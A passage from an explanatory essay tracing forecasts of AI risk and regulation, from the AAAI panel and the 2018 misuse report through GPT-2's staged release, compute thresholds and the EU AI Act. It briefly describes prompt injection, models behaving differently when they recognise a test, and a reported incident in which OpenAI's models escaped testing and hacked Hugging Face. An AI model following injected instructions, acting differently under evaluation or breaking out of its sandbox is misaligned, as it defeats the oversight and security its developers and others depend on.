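This was a good case against passing a law in 2009 but a poor reason to reassure the public, since the AAAI panel published neither a probability for the danger nor the evidence that would change its mind. Some experts may also have dismissed arguments they hardly knew. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so this finding does not show that reading about it changes minds.

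### Why researchers changed their minds

About five years later, Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz, said that many researchers now thought progress was accelerating dramatically. The main reason, he said in *Intelligence Explosion*, was that machines had begun to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning programs that assumed something else would supply the perception, and deep learning could now do so. Its central ideas dated from the 1980s, but it needed far more data and computing power than anyone had then. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted this advance and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. Companies such as Google and Facebook were also investing on a scale new to the field.

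Selman saw no agreement on what to do. He thought researchers might support a ban on autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder. He preferred to build in safeguards, including separate AI programs that "watch" over a running system. Developers now use AI models to monitor other models in much the same way.

Forecasts changed more after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. That date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a one-in-ten chance that advanced AI would lead to an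 outcome as bad as human extinction.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had made much of modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 and said he had previously thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. That month he and many other leading researchers signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

These researchers changed their minds late because they were reacting to systems they could use, though that is a better reason to change one's mind than a philosophical argument.

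### How the panels and the theorists score

Compared on the four questions used for the official texts, these sources differ clearly on the problem but much less on the remedy. The table omits the survey by Grace and colleagues because it proposed no policy.

| | Problem | Mechanism | Object | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, 1973–74 | Partly: unsafe autonomous machines | No | No: separate products | Partly: a review board that sets standards |
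| AAAI panel, 2009 | Partly: cyberattack, but doubted loss of control | Partly: software that learns about its target | No | Little: research and vigilance |
| Stanford panel, 2016 | Little | No | No: uses and sectors | Partly: expertise in government, freedom to test |
| Wiener, 1960 | Yes: loss of control | Partly: learned strategies, wrong purpose | No | None |
| Good, 1965 | Yes: loss of control | Partly: neural circuits, self-improvement | Partly: a general machine | None |
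| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Yes: loss of control | Partly: training that teaches the wrong goal | Partly: a general machine | Little: technical research |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes: loss of control | Partly: deception under test, racing | Partly: general machines and the projects building them | Partly: confinement, tripwires, cooperation |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Yes: loss of control | Partly: self-improvement, racing | Partly: developers | Little: voluntary principles |
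| Dafoe, 2018 | Yes: loss of control, racing | Partly: rising capability, competition | Partly: developers and their inputs | Partly: measurement and verification, as questions |

The yeses in the theorists' column call for some caution. Loss of control on the scale they feared has not happened. They also wrote about little besides that danger, so a person who read only Good or Yudkowsky would have learned nothing about biased scoring programs or voice-cloning fraud. The AAAI panel's warnings about malware and artificial affection have already largely come true.

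A legislature took up the theorists' ideas before ChatGPT was released. In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution endorsing all 23 Asilomar principles, including the one on self-improving systems. The resolution placed no duty on any company. The legislature passed its first bill on frontier models, SB 1047, six years later.

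## Forecasts of misuse and proposals to test and monitor models, 2018 to 2021

Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried that a machine might pursue a goal nobody had meant to give it. A machine that does exactly what its user wants can also be dangerous if the user is a criminal, a terrorist or a dictator. In February 2017, a month after the conference that produced the Asilomar principles, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met at the University of Oxford to discuss that danger. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) set out the conclusions a year later. Its 26 authors included Clark, Dafoe, Bryson and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. The House of Lords committee drew on their work that spring. Of the 22 guidelines Hagendorff compared, the report is the only one that deals wholly with misuse.

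Rosenberg (1988) had earlier used the word "misuse" more broadly. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* explored how people might misuse expert systems (programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow problem), computer vision, robots and language understanding. Rosenberg, a Canadian computer scientist, feared that intelligence agencies would combine automatic interpretation of tape recordings with electronic files to watch people. He also feared that organisations would treat an expert system's answer as the only correct one, and he listed limited entry-level opportunities among the likely problems at work. These harms can occur without an attacker, when an employer or an official uses a product much as its maker intended.

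### Three kinds of security and a five-year horizon

Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate attempts to undermine someone's security. They covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or seemed plausible within five years. That period ended in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. They left out accidents. They also left out indirect threats such as mass unemployment, and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety, which they thought urgent but beyond their scope.

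*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sorted attacks by what the attacker damages. Digital security concerns computers and data, physical security concerns people and buildings, and political security concerns a society's ability to debate truthfully and choose its policies. In all three areas, the report forecast that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change what attacks are typically like.

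Their main example of an expanding threat was spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a message for one particular victim. Suppose the research and writing take an hour of work worth $30, one message in 20 succeeds, and a success brings in $400. Each message then earns $20 on average and costs $30, so only richer victims are worth attacking. If software does the same work for ten cents, the average profit is $19.90 per message, and victims who would lose $400 become worth attacking too. More people can also afford to try, and to try more often. The fraudster might not need to speak the victim's language.

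*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted new threats from the use of AI for tasks that people cannot do unaided, such as imitating a stranger's voice perfectly or steering thousands of drones at once. It also predicted attacks on weaknesses in AI systems themselves, such as altering a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it. It forecast that attacks would become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI.

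"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in early 2018, found no publicly documented attack that used AI and drew its evidence from demonstrations. Security researchers had built a program that wrote tweets to suit each recipient's interests, and many recipients clicked on the links. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency had held a contest in which programs attacked one another while defending themselves, but the winner did poorly against human experts. Even so, 62 per cent of respondents to a survey at Black Hat, a large security conference, expected attackers to use AI within a year.

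### The forecasts against recorded cases

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* described 19 kinds of attack, with the caveat that these were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". Some might not become possible within five years, and others were already happening on a small scale. The paper therefore deserves less blame for scenarios that never occurred, and less credit for those that did, than if it had made firm forecasts. The table covers the best-known scenarios.

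| Scenario | Recorded case | By February 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing messages that software tailors to the victim | North Korean and Iranian hackers drafted phishing material with OpenAI's models (disclosed in 2024) | Mostly demonstrations | Yes |
| Voice cloning | A British energy firm lost €220,000 to a caller who sounded like its parent company's chief executive (2019) | Yes | Yes, and common |
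| Impersonation on a video call | The $25 million fraud in Hong Kong (2024) | No | Yes, a year late |
| Automated hacking | The spying campaign against about 30 organisations (2025) | No | Yes, more than two years late |
| Automated, personalised propaganda | Five influence operations using OpenAI's models (disclosed in 2024) | Mainly fake profile pictures | Partly: a good deal of it, with little proven effect |
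| Fake video of politicians | President Zelensky of Ukraine appearing to tell his soldiers to surrender (2022) | Yes, but crude | Yes |
| Swarms of autonomous attack drones | The Israeli army's reported use of a swarm in Gaza (2021) | Only by a state | No clear case of terrorists using one |
| Altered signs that make driverless cars crash | Laboratory demonstrations | No | No known case |

The forecasts about fraud were the most accurate. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" suggested that a chatbot might eventually appear as another person in a video chat, which is close to what happened in Hong Kong. The energy firm's case is less certain than it looks, because the account came from its insurer and nobody has identified the software the caller used. AI-written phishing is harder to count, since a well-written email doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it, but experiments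 give some idea of how effective it can be. In 2024 Fred Heiding of Harvard and his colleagues sent test messages to 101 people. The share who clicked on the link was 54 per cent for messages written entirely by AI, 54 per cent for messages by human experts and 12 per cent for generic phishing.

Automated hacking arrived after the five years had passed, but it matched some details of what the authors had described. They had imagined criminals using AI to estimate how much each victim could pay and to handle the ransom. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used one of its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organisations, analyse their finances and choose how much to demand. Three months later it disclosed a spying campaign in which, by the company's estimate, people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work. That campaign also resembles the AAAI panel's 2009 warning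 about malware. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws by AI models among documented concerns.

The 2018 scenarios covered deliberate misuse, so they left out some of the most alarming hacks of 2026, which nobody intended. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped from testing and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. Someone who relied on the 2018 scenarios would have looked for a criminal or a hostile state behind such an attack. Leaving out accidents made the subject manageable in 2018, but a defender has to close the same security hole whether or not anyone intended the attack.

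The record on politics is mixed. OpenAI said in 2024 that none of the five influence operations had gained a noticeably larger audience by using its models. The authors expected personalisation to make propaganda much more powerful. In an experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024), political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to each reader were persuasive, but not significantly more so than its untailored ones. The test used a model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of what later models can do.

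Brundage and colleagues were right that fake video would also help people deny real events. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced a genuine photograph of a crowd greeting his opponent, Kamala Harris. Brundage and colleagues paid too little attention to private victims. They noted that deepfakes began in late 2017 with faces swapped into pornography, but treated this mainly as an early sign that people would stop trusting video. Fake sexual images of women and girls became one of the most common harms, and the European Union now bans apps that make them.

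In one of the report's short stories, police arrest a man because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a threat. Within a week of the report's publication, Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, were already using a predictive policing system to pick out people for investigation and detention.

The physical attacks imagined in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), such as a cleaning robot carrying a bomb to a finance minister, have matched later events least well. Cheap drones have transformed the war in Ukraine, but people pilot most of them, as the paper recognised was true of drones in 2018. An attacker can copy software at almost no cost, but has to buy each drone and take a risk to obtain each explosive charge. The paper recognised that controls on explosives would help, and these controls may be a large part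 of why drone swarms have not appeared outside armies.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted in 2018 that attackers would exploit flaws in AI systems, and gave altered images and corrupted training data as examples. The general prediction held up better than the examples. The characteristic attack on a language model is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read, and the agent may follow them instead of its user's. This attack became possible only after people gave access to their accounts to programs that follow instructions in ordinary language.

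### Biological weapons and the unskilled attacker

Many people now think first of biological weapons when they consider the misuse of frontier models, and California's definition of catastrophic risk lists helping someone make one first. The 2018 paper's scenarios barely mention this danger. Its main text treats biology chiefly as a field to learn from. The paper cites the debate on experiments that make viruses more dangerous as a good example of scientists discussing what to publish, and the 1975 Asilomar conference as a case of researchers pausing risky work themselves.

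They did, however, describe the mechanism behind worries about biology, in a scenario where AI gives unskilled people abilities that used to take expertise. Their example was a long-range rifle that aims itself. California's law describes the same process when it refers to expert-level help with a weapon. A reader in 2018 could have replaced the rifle with a pathogen, but would have had to imagine a program that could answer a beginner's questions on laboratory work, which no language model of the time could do.

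"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) came closest to describing a general-purpose model in its conclusion, which warned of powerful systems with a "just add your own goals" property. These systems would take little expertise to use, and the harm they did would depend on who was using them. The report placed them in the longer term, beyond its five-year forecast. Its warning fairly describes the problem that developers of frontier models have had since 2023.

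### Four remedies and what became of them

Brundage and colleagues presented most of their remedies as research questions because they did not want to propose detailed rules that might not work. Four of the remedies have clear counterparts today.

Red teaming came from computer security, where experts attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) recommended that AI developers do this extensively. A red team at the time would mostly have tested whether an attacker could fool or break into an AI system. Tests in 2026, including those that laws require developers to report, also examine what the system could help an attacker do.

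Under **controlled access**, customers would use a model over the internet without getting a copy, so the provider could watch for abuse and cut off abusers. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 this way from June 2020, and most of the strongest models are now available only this way. The paper asked how the arrangement would survive once more people could build comparable systems. Open-weight models have made this a serious problem.

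Risk assessment before publication was already normal in biotechnology. The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether it would be premature in AI, where researchers usually published their methods and often their code. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began asking researchers to discuss in each paper how their work might cause harm. Today's frontier AI laws focus on the release of models rather than the publication of methods.

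**Resource monitoring** would have covered hardware, talent, code and data. Hardware was the most promising of these to monitor because, as the paper noted, attackers could obtain software and scientific findings much more easily than powerful computers. This reasoning became the basis for compute thresholds five years later.

Judged against the frontier laws, the report identified the right problem because it warned about cyberattacks, although it missed biological weapons. It was partly right about the mechanism. It predicted that AI would make skilled work easier for attackers, but it usually described a separate tool for each kind of attack. It was weakest on what to regulate. Its advice was mostly for researchers, drone makers and online platforms, and it suggested only in passing that large models on big companies' computers might be a useful place for control. It did better on the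 remedy than any text from 2016 or 2017, though it raised these measures as questions more often than it recommended them.

### The staged release of GPT-2

A year after the report, OpenAI tried two of its ideas. On 14 February 2019 the company described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on about eight million web pages. It published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. Brundage, Clark and Amodei, who had worked on the 2018 report, were all at OpenAI by then, which is strong evidence that the report influenced the decision.

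The company released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. A **staged release** is meant to let outsiders study a weaker model and build defences against it before a stronger one is public. If serious misuse appears at one stage, the developer can delay the next.

Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its results. Some suspected a publicity stunt, since calling a model too dangerous to release would attract more press coverage than its writing ability alone. Critics also pointed out that withholding a model hampers academics more than a well-funded attacker. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the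 same size and estimated that anyone could repeat the work for about $50,000 of computing time.

OpenAI replied that it was running an experiment. It expected later models to be more dangerous and thought researchers should get used to weighing the risks before publishing. When the company released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell University survey, people had rated the credibility of the full model's texts at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already available, so the last delay had protected people from very little. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone.

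Delaying GPT-2's full release could not settle the argument, because a lack of misuse could mean either that the delay worked or that the model was too weak to be worth misusing. The second explanation is more likely, since little misuse followed the full release either. The critics were probably right about GPT-2, though OpenAI was probably right about its successors.

Commercial motives then made OpenAI's reasons for withholding models harder to judge. The company never offered GPT-3 for download, which limited misuse and also gave it a product to sell. Brundage and colleagues had already warned companies not to cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy that served their competitive position.

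### Verifiable claims and government measurement

If a company decides for itself what is safe to release, other people need some way to check its reasons. By April 2020, companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders could not tell whether they kept to them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published that month by Brundage, Avin and more than 50 others, called for developers to make verifiable claims, meaning claims that other people could find evidence for or against. A developer might say, for example, that it had tested a system thoroughly for bias.

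They proposed ten mechanisms of three kinds:

- institutional ones, namely audits by third parties, red-team exercises, payments to people who find bias or safety problems, and the sharing of incident reports;
- software ones, namely records of how a system was built and used, research on explaining its behaviour, and methods of training on private data without exposing them;
- hardware ones, namely secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and money for academics to buy computing power of their own.

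A university that cannot afford to run a large model has no way to check the developer's claims about it.

Several of these mechanisms have since become law or common practice. Under California's SB 53, companies design their own precautions and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check what they say. The Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "trust but verify". In 2026 Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which grew out of Scherer's and Hadfield's ideas and had failed to pass the year before. It creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Another new law sets up a state register of AI auditors. There has been less progress in explaining models' behaviour.

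In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, by then at Anthropic, argued that governments should measure AI systems themselves. They said legislators were always late because they learned of a new capability only when a company announced it or it harmed someone. In their view, a public body that tested systems continuously could notice that a capability was improving quickly, or that a product already on sale was causing harm, while there was still time to respond.

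Whittlestone and Clark wanted to measure both what AI could do in research and what it was doing in society. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had set a precedent for part of this by testing face recognition programs for years. In 2019 it reported that many of them falsely matched Asian and African American faces between 10 and 100 times as often as white ones. The institute could not ban a product, but its figures gave buyers and legislators better evidence than the vendors' claims.

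Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded two years after the paper, does much of what the paper proposed, and so does CAISI, part of the American standards institute NIST. Clark continued to make the case in public, telling the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that governments needed the ability to test AI systems and should not leave the matter to companies. He was clearly pressing the idea on governments just before they acted, though that does not prove that the paper led to the institutes.

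Frontier models are harder to measure than face recognition programs, which do one task and cannot detect a test. A frontier model has many uses, developers can train it to score well on known tests, and, as Bostrom warned, it may behave differently if it recognises one. Measurement also achieves little if the body doing it depends on companies for access. In 2026 a developer was still choosing much of what the public could see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its own risk assessment teams. That would meet part of Whittlestone and Clark's aim, but the company is choosing the measures and no government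 is doing the measuring.

### How much foresight this required

Brundage and colleagues deserve the most credit for anticipating the technology because they published four months before OpenAI released the first GPT model. The 2020 report came after GPT-2 and shortly before GPT-3, and Whittlestone and Clark wrote more than a year after GPT-3. Both proposals were late, since language models were by then clearly improving quickly and could do many things. Clark had watched OpenAI develop two generations of them while he worked there.

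The idea of monitoring progress was older, since in 2016 the White House had asked companies to report on milestones. Later proposals added practical detail on who should measure, what evidence to collect and how outsiders could check it. Working out these details required less foresight about machines than understanding of institutions. In 2021 it was still not obvious that governments would soon employ people to test whether chatbots could help weapon makers. Most officials thought of AI regulation in terms of particular uses, such as hiring and policing.

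### How a compute threshold works

The proposal to monitor computing power became practical once researchers began to measure it. In May 2018 Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI calculated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. None of the proposals from 2018 to 2021 set an amount of computation above which legal requirements would apply. President Biden's order did so in 2023, and the state laws kept its threshold of 10^26 operations.

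An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. For each token of training text, the computer uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. A common estimate of training compute is therefore:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations, less than a three-hundredth of SB 53's threshold of 10^26. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^25 operations, which is still below the threshold. But SB 53 also counts later training. If the developer used another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply.

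A threshold of this kind is useful because the developer can work out before training starts whether it will cross it, and a small company is unlikely to do so by accident. If a modern chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations. A regulator can find a project of that size from its electricity use and chip purchases. The threshold also works without prior agreement on what makes a model dangerous.

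Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is what legislators care about. Better methods produce the same ability with less computation, for example by using only some of the parameters for each token. If the model with 500 billion parameters uses 100 billion of them at a time, its initial training takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations instead of 6 × 10^25. DeepSeek's model of December 2024 works this way, and its published figures imply a total of about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 per cent of the threshold.

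### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026 it emerged that this weakness already affected some of the leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user, replied that Anthropic's statement was consistent with its strongest models having used more.

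Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could on its own miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had recommended since June that the threshold be lowered to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden its rivals.

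A lower computation threshold alone would probably not have brought the Hugging Face incident under SB 53's reporting rule. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, in the state's view, the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. The rule mostly concerns serious harm, so a break-in that hurts nobody could fall outside it however much computation went into the model. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin.

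Lowering the threshold also helps only for a limited time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, what took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below Anthropic's proposed threshold. Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress at that rate. Legislators could let an agency adjust the figure regularly, but a threshold that keeps falling will eventually cover many ordinary models along with the dangerous ones.

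*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a different measure, **pretraining loss**, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers often express it as perplexity. If a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower figure means a better model, whether the improvement came from more computation or from cleverer methods. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that companies set limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

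Loss measures ability more directly than computation does, but it doesn't reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It would also be awkward in law because loss depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so a regulator would have to standardize both before comparing two companies.

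Regulators could instead select models by testing them for dangerous abilities, as the White House's order of June 2026 does for cyber risk. A developer can complete such a test only after training the model, and the most thorough tests are expensive, so computation remains useful as an inexpensive first filter. Regulators could require developers to test models trained with more than a fairly low amount of computation, then use the results to decide which models need further precautions. Some harmless models would still have to be tested, and developers would not have to test dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

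## The EU AI Act, drafted before ChatGPT and rewritten after it

A compute threshold is useful only to legislators who have decided to regulate models. The European Commission chose to regulate uses instead when it proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on the final terms just over a year after the release. The successive drafts therefore record what European legislators thought about general-purpose models before and after the public could try one.

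### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission had consulted widely. A group of 52 experts advised it, and it received 1,215 contributions to a public consultation in 2020. Most respondents wanted the rules to depend on risk, judged sector by sector and case by case. In the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), officials sorted AI by what people would use it for:

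- They would ban a few uses outright, including subliminal manipulation likely to cause harm, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live face recognition by the police in public places.
- They would allow high-risk uses on conditions. These were safety components of products such as machinery and toys, and a list of uses in eight areas, set out in an annex called Annex III. The areas included education, employment, essential services and policing.
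- They would require disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. A company would have to let people know that they were dealing with a machine, and anyone using AI to make a deepfake would have to say so.
- They would leave everything else to voluntary codes of conduct.

Typical high-risk products were programs that score exams, sort job applications or rate borrowers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI*. The provider, the company that develops such a product and sells it under its own name, would have to use suitable data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and show that the product was accurate and secure. Most providers of systems listed in Annex III could check their own compliance. They would also have to register the product in a public database and report serious incidents. The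 Commission estimated that compliance, including verification, would cost €9,000 to €14,500 for an average system worth €170,000.

The Commission called its proposal future-proof, and its definition of AI was broad enough to include chatbots. It covered software that generates "content" as well as predictions and decisions, and it did not require a physical body, as the Parliament's 2017 resolution had for robots. The Commission could also add uses to Annex III later, but only within the eight areas already in the annex. It had listed uses whose risks "have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". Biased hiring programs clearly met that test in 2021, but a model that might help someone make a weapon did not.

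### A recruitment tool built on GPT-3

The high-risk rules depended on a product's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider has in mind and describes in the instructions and advertising. Suppose a start-up with ten employees builds a program that ranks job applicants by sending their applications to GPT-3. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so the start-up must show that the training data were suitable and that the system is accurate and robust. But it has never seen GPT-3's training data and cannot repair the model. OpenAI has the data and could repair the model, but it does not have these duties because it sells GPT-3 for summarising, translating and answering questions, none of which is on the list of high-risk uses.

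A shop might use a model to write birthday verses, which need hardly any regulation, and a fraudster might use the same model to write phishing emails. Product safety law works through companies that openly sell something for a stated purpose. It does little to prevent misuse, because fraudsters will not register their products in a public database.

GPT-3 had been on sale for ten months when the Commission published its proposal, so the technology was already known. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) compared the attempt to cover general-purpose systems to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

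Of the four questions used for the earlier proposals, the Commission did best on remedy, because its requirements for documentation, testing before sale and incident reports have counterparts in the frontier laws. It did badly on the object of regulation, because it regulated applications. The misuse it mentioned was manipulation, exploitation and social control, rather than weapons or cyberattacks.

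### Who raised the gap before ChatGPT

In August 2021, researchers from Cambridge and Valencia sent the European Commission their *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone et al., 2021). They named GPT-3 and gave the example of a company that adapts a general language model for legal or healthcare decisions. They could not tell from the proposal whether that company or the model's developer had to meet the requirements, and they urged the Commission to settle this before such models became dominant in the market.

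They also objected to the limit of eight areas. A digital assistant that gave medical, legal or financial advice did not appear to fall into any of them, although bad advice could do serious harm. Many people now use chatbots for such advice. Clarke and colleagues suggested that the public database might one day record a system's parameters and the computing power used to train it.

The Council's first response was to exempt the developer of a general-purpose system. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Under its new Article 52a, supplying a general-purpose system would not by itself bring anyone under the Act, and whoever gave the system a high-risk purpose would become its provider. This removed the ambiguity that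 Clarke and colleagues had noticed, but placed the whole burden on firms like the start-up. The Slovenian text also required the Commission to review the high-risk list every two years, rather than every year as in the original proposal.

Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022) reports that Lilian Edwards, a law professor, criticised the article in March 2022 for covering only the company that adapts or deploys a system. That May the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar principles, made the fullest case for covering developers. In its example, an image-recognition program that identifies skin cancer has one intended purpose and one that finds potholes has another. A general-purpose system might do both, along with many things its developer never intended.

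The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) also noted that GPT-3 had unexpectedly learned to write simple programs. Later frontier laws are also based on the idea that models can gain unexpected abilities. The institute wanted developers to assess foreseeable misuse, give customers safety information, keep looking for new risks and have an outside body assess the system before sale. It cited a warning from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, that small companies might find it impossible to comply on a developer's behalf and could lose access to the best systems.

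In April 2022 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two rapporteurs, proposed adding text generators to the high-risk list in the European Parliament's draft report. Their amendment covered systems that write news articles, novels or scientific papers that would "falsely appear to a person to be human-generated and authentic". It came seven months before ChatGPT and describes it well. But the rapporteurs were concerned about deception rather than dangerous knowledge, and their wording would have put a program for writing novels in the same high-risk category as one for assessing suspects.

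All these warnings count as late, but they show that careful readers of the proposal could see the gap, and that several of them explained it to the Commission, the Council or the Parliament in time.

### What the opponents answered

In September 2022, OpenAI gave European officials a white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself. The company acknowledged that customers could put the model to high-risk uses, but said it already controlled those uses. For example, it would refuse a customer who wanted GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might accept one who wanted help wording a job advertisement. This argument was reasonable for a model that people could reach only through OpenAI's own service, but it did not apply to open-weight models such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, which its developers had released for download in August.

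A draft that France wrote during its Council presidency would have let a developer avoid the high-risk requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. OpenAI's best argument was that this gave developers a reason not to investigate misuse. It proposed giving the exemption to developers that regularly looked for misuse and took reasonable measures against it. The company also feared that it might need a new assessment whenever it updated a model, even to make it safer.

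In September 2022, ten trade associations led by the software industry's BSA (2022) asked legislators to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. They argued that including it would overturn the risk-based approach, place nearly impossible duties on low-risk products and harm open-source development. They had a point about the definitions. Mozilla (2022) thought the proposals let the original developers off too lightly, but it also noted that they would cover ordinary object-detection models that cloud companies already sold widely. A definition based only on the number of possible uses cannot distinguish such a model from GPT-3.

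Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, contrasted the white paper with OpenAI's public calls for stronger rules. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that an agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Microsoft and Google also lobbied to reduce the Act's burden on large AI providers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI allegedly lobbied EU*.

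### The rewriting of 2023

The Council of the EU (2022) adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so its members had settled most of the text before seeing ChatGPT. They had moved far from the Slovenian exemption. The table shows what each version would have required of the company that developed the model behind the recruitment tool. The start-up would have kept its own high-risk duties under every version.

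| Version | Date | Duties of the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | Unclear, probably none |
| Slovenian text | November 2021 | None |
| Rapporteurs' draft | April 2022 | High-risk requirements, if the model is meant to write convincing text |
| Council's position | December 2022 | High-risk requirements, adapted by a later rule, unless the developer excludes high-risk uses |
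| Parliament's position | June 2023 | Risk reduction, data checks, documentation and registration |
| Final agreement | December 2023 | Documentation; also testing and risk reduction if the model poses systemic risk |

*Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024) describes how quickly ChatGPT affected the Parliament. Early in 2023, Tudorache told Reuters that he did not expect the Act to deal with generative AI in depth. In February, he and his co-rapporteur Benifei reportedly suggested adding systems such as ChatGPT to the high-risk list. The paper calls this a stark shift from the 2021 proposal, but the two had suggested nearly the same thing in April 2022. ChatGPT revived the idea and brought it far more attention.

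Other legislators thought a program that only generated text was not risky at all, and the Parliament dropped the classification. On 14 June 2023 it voted instead for duties on the developers of all foundation models, regardless of how customers used them. OpenAI had therefore kept its products off the high-risk list, as it wanted, but faced rules for the model itself.

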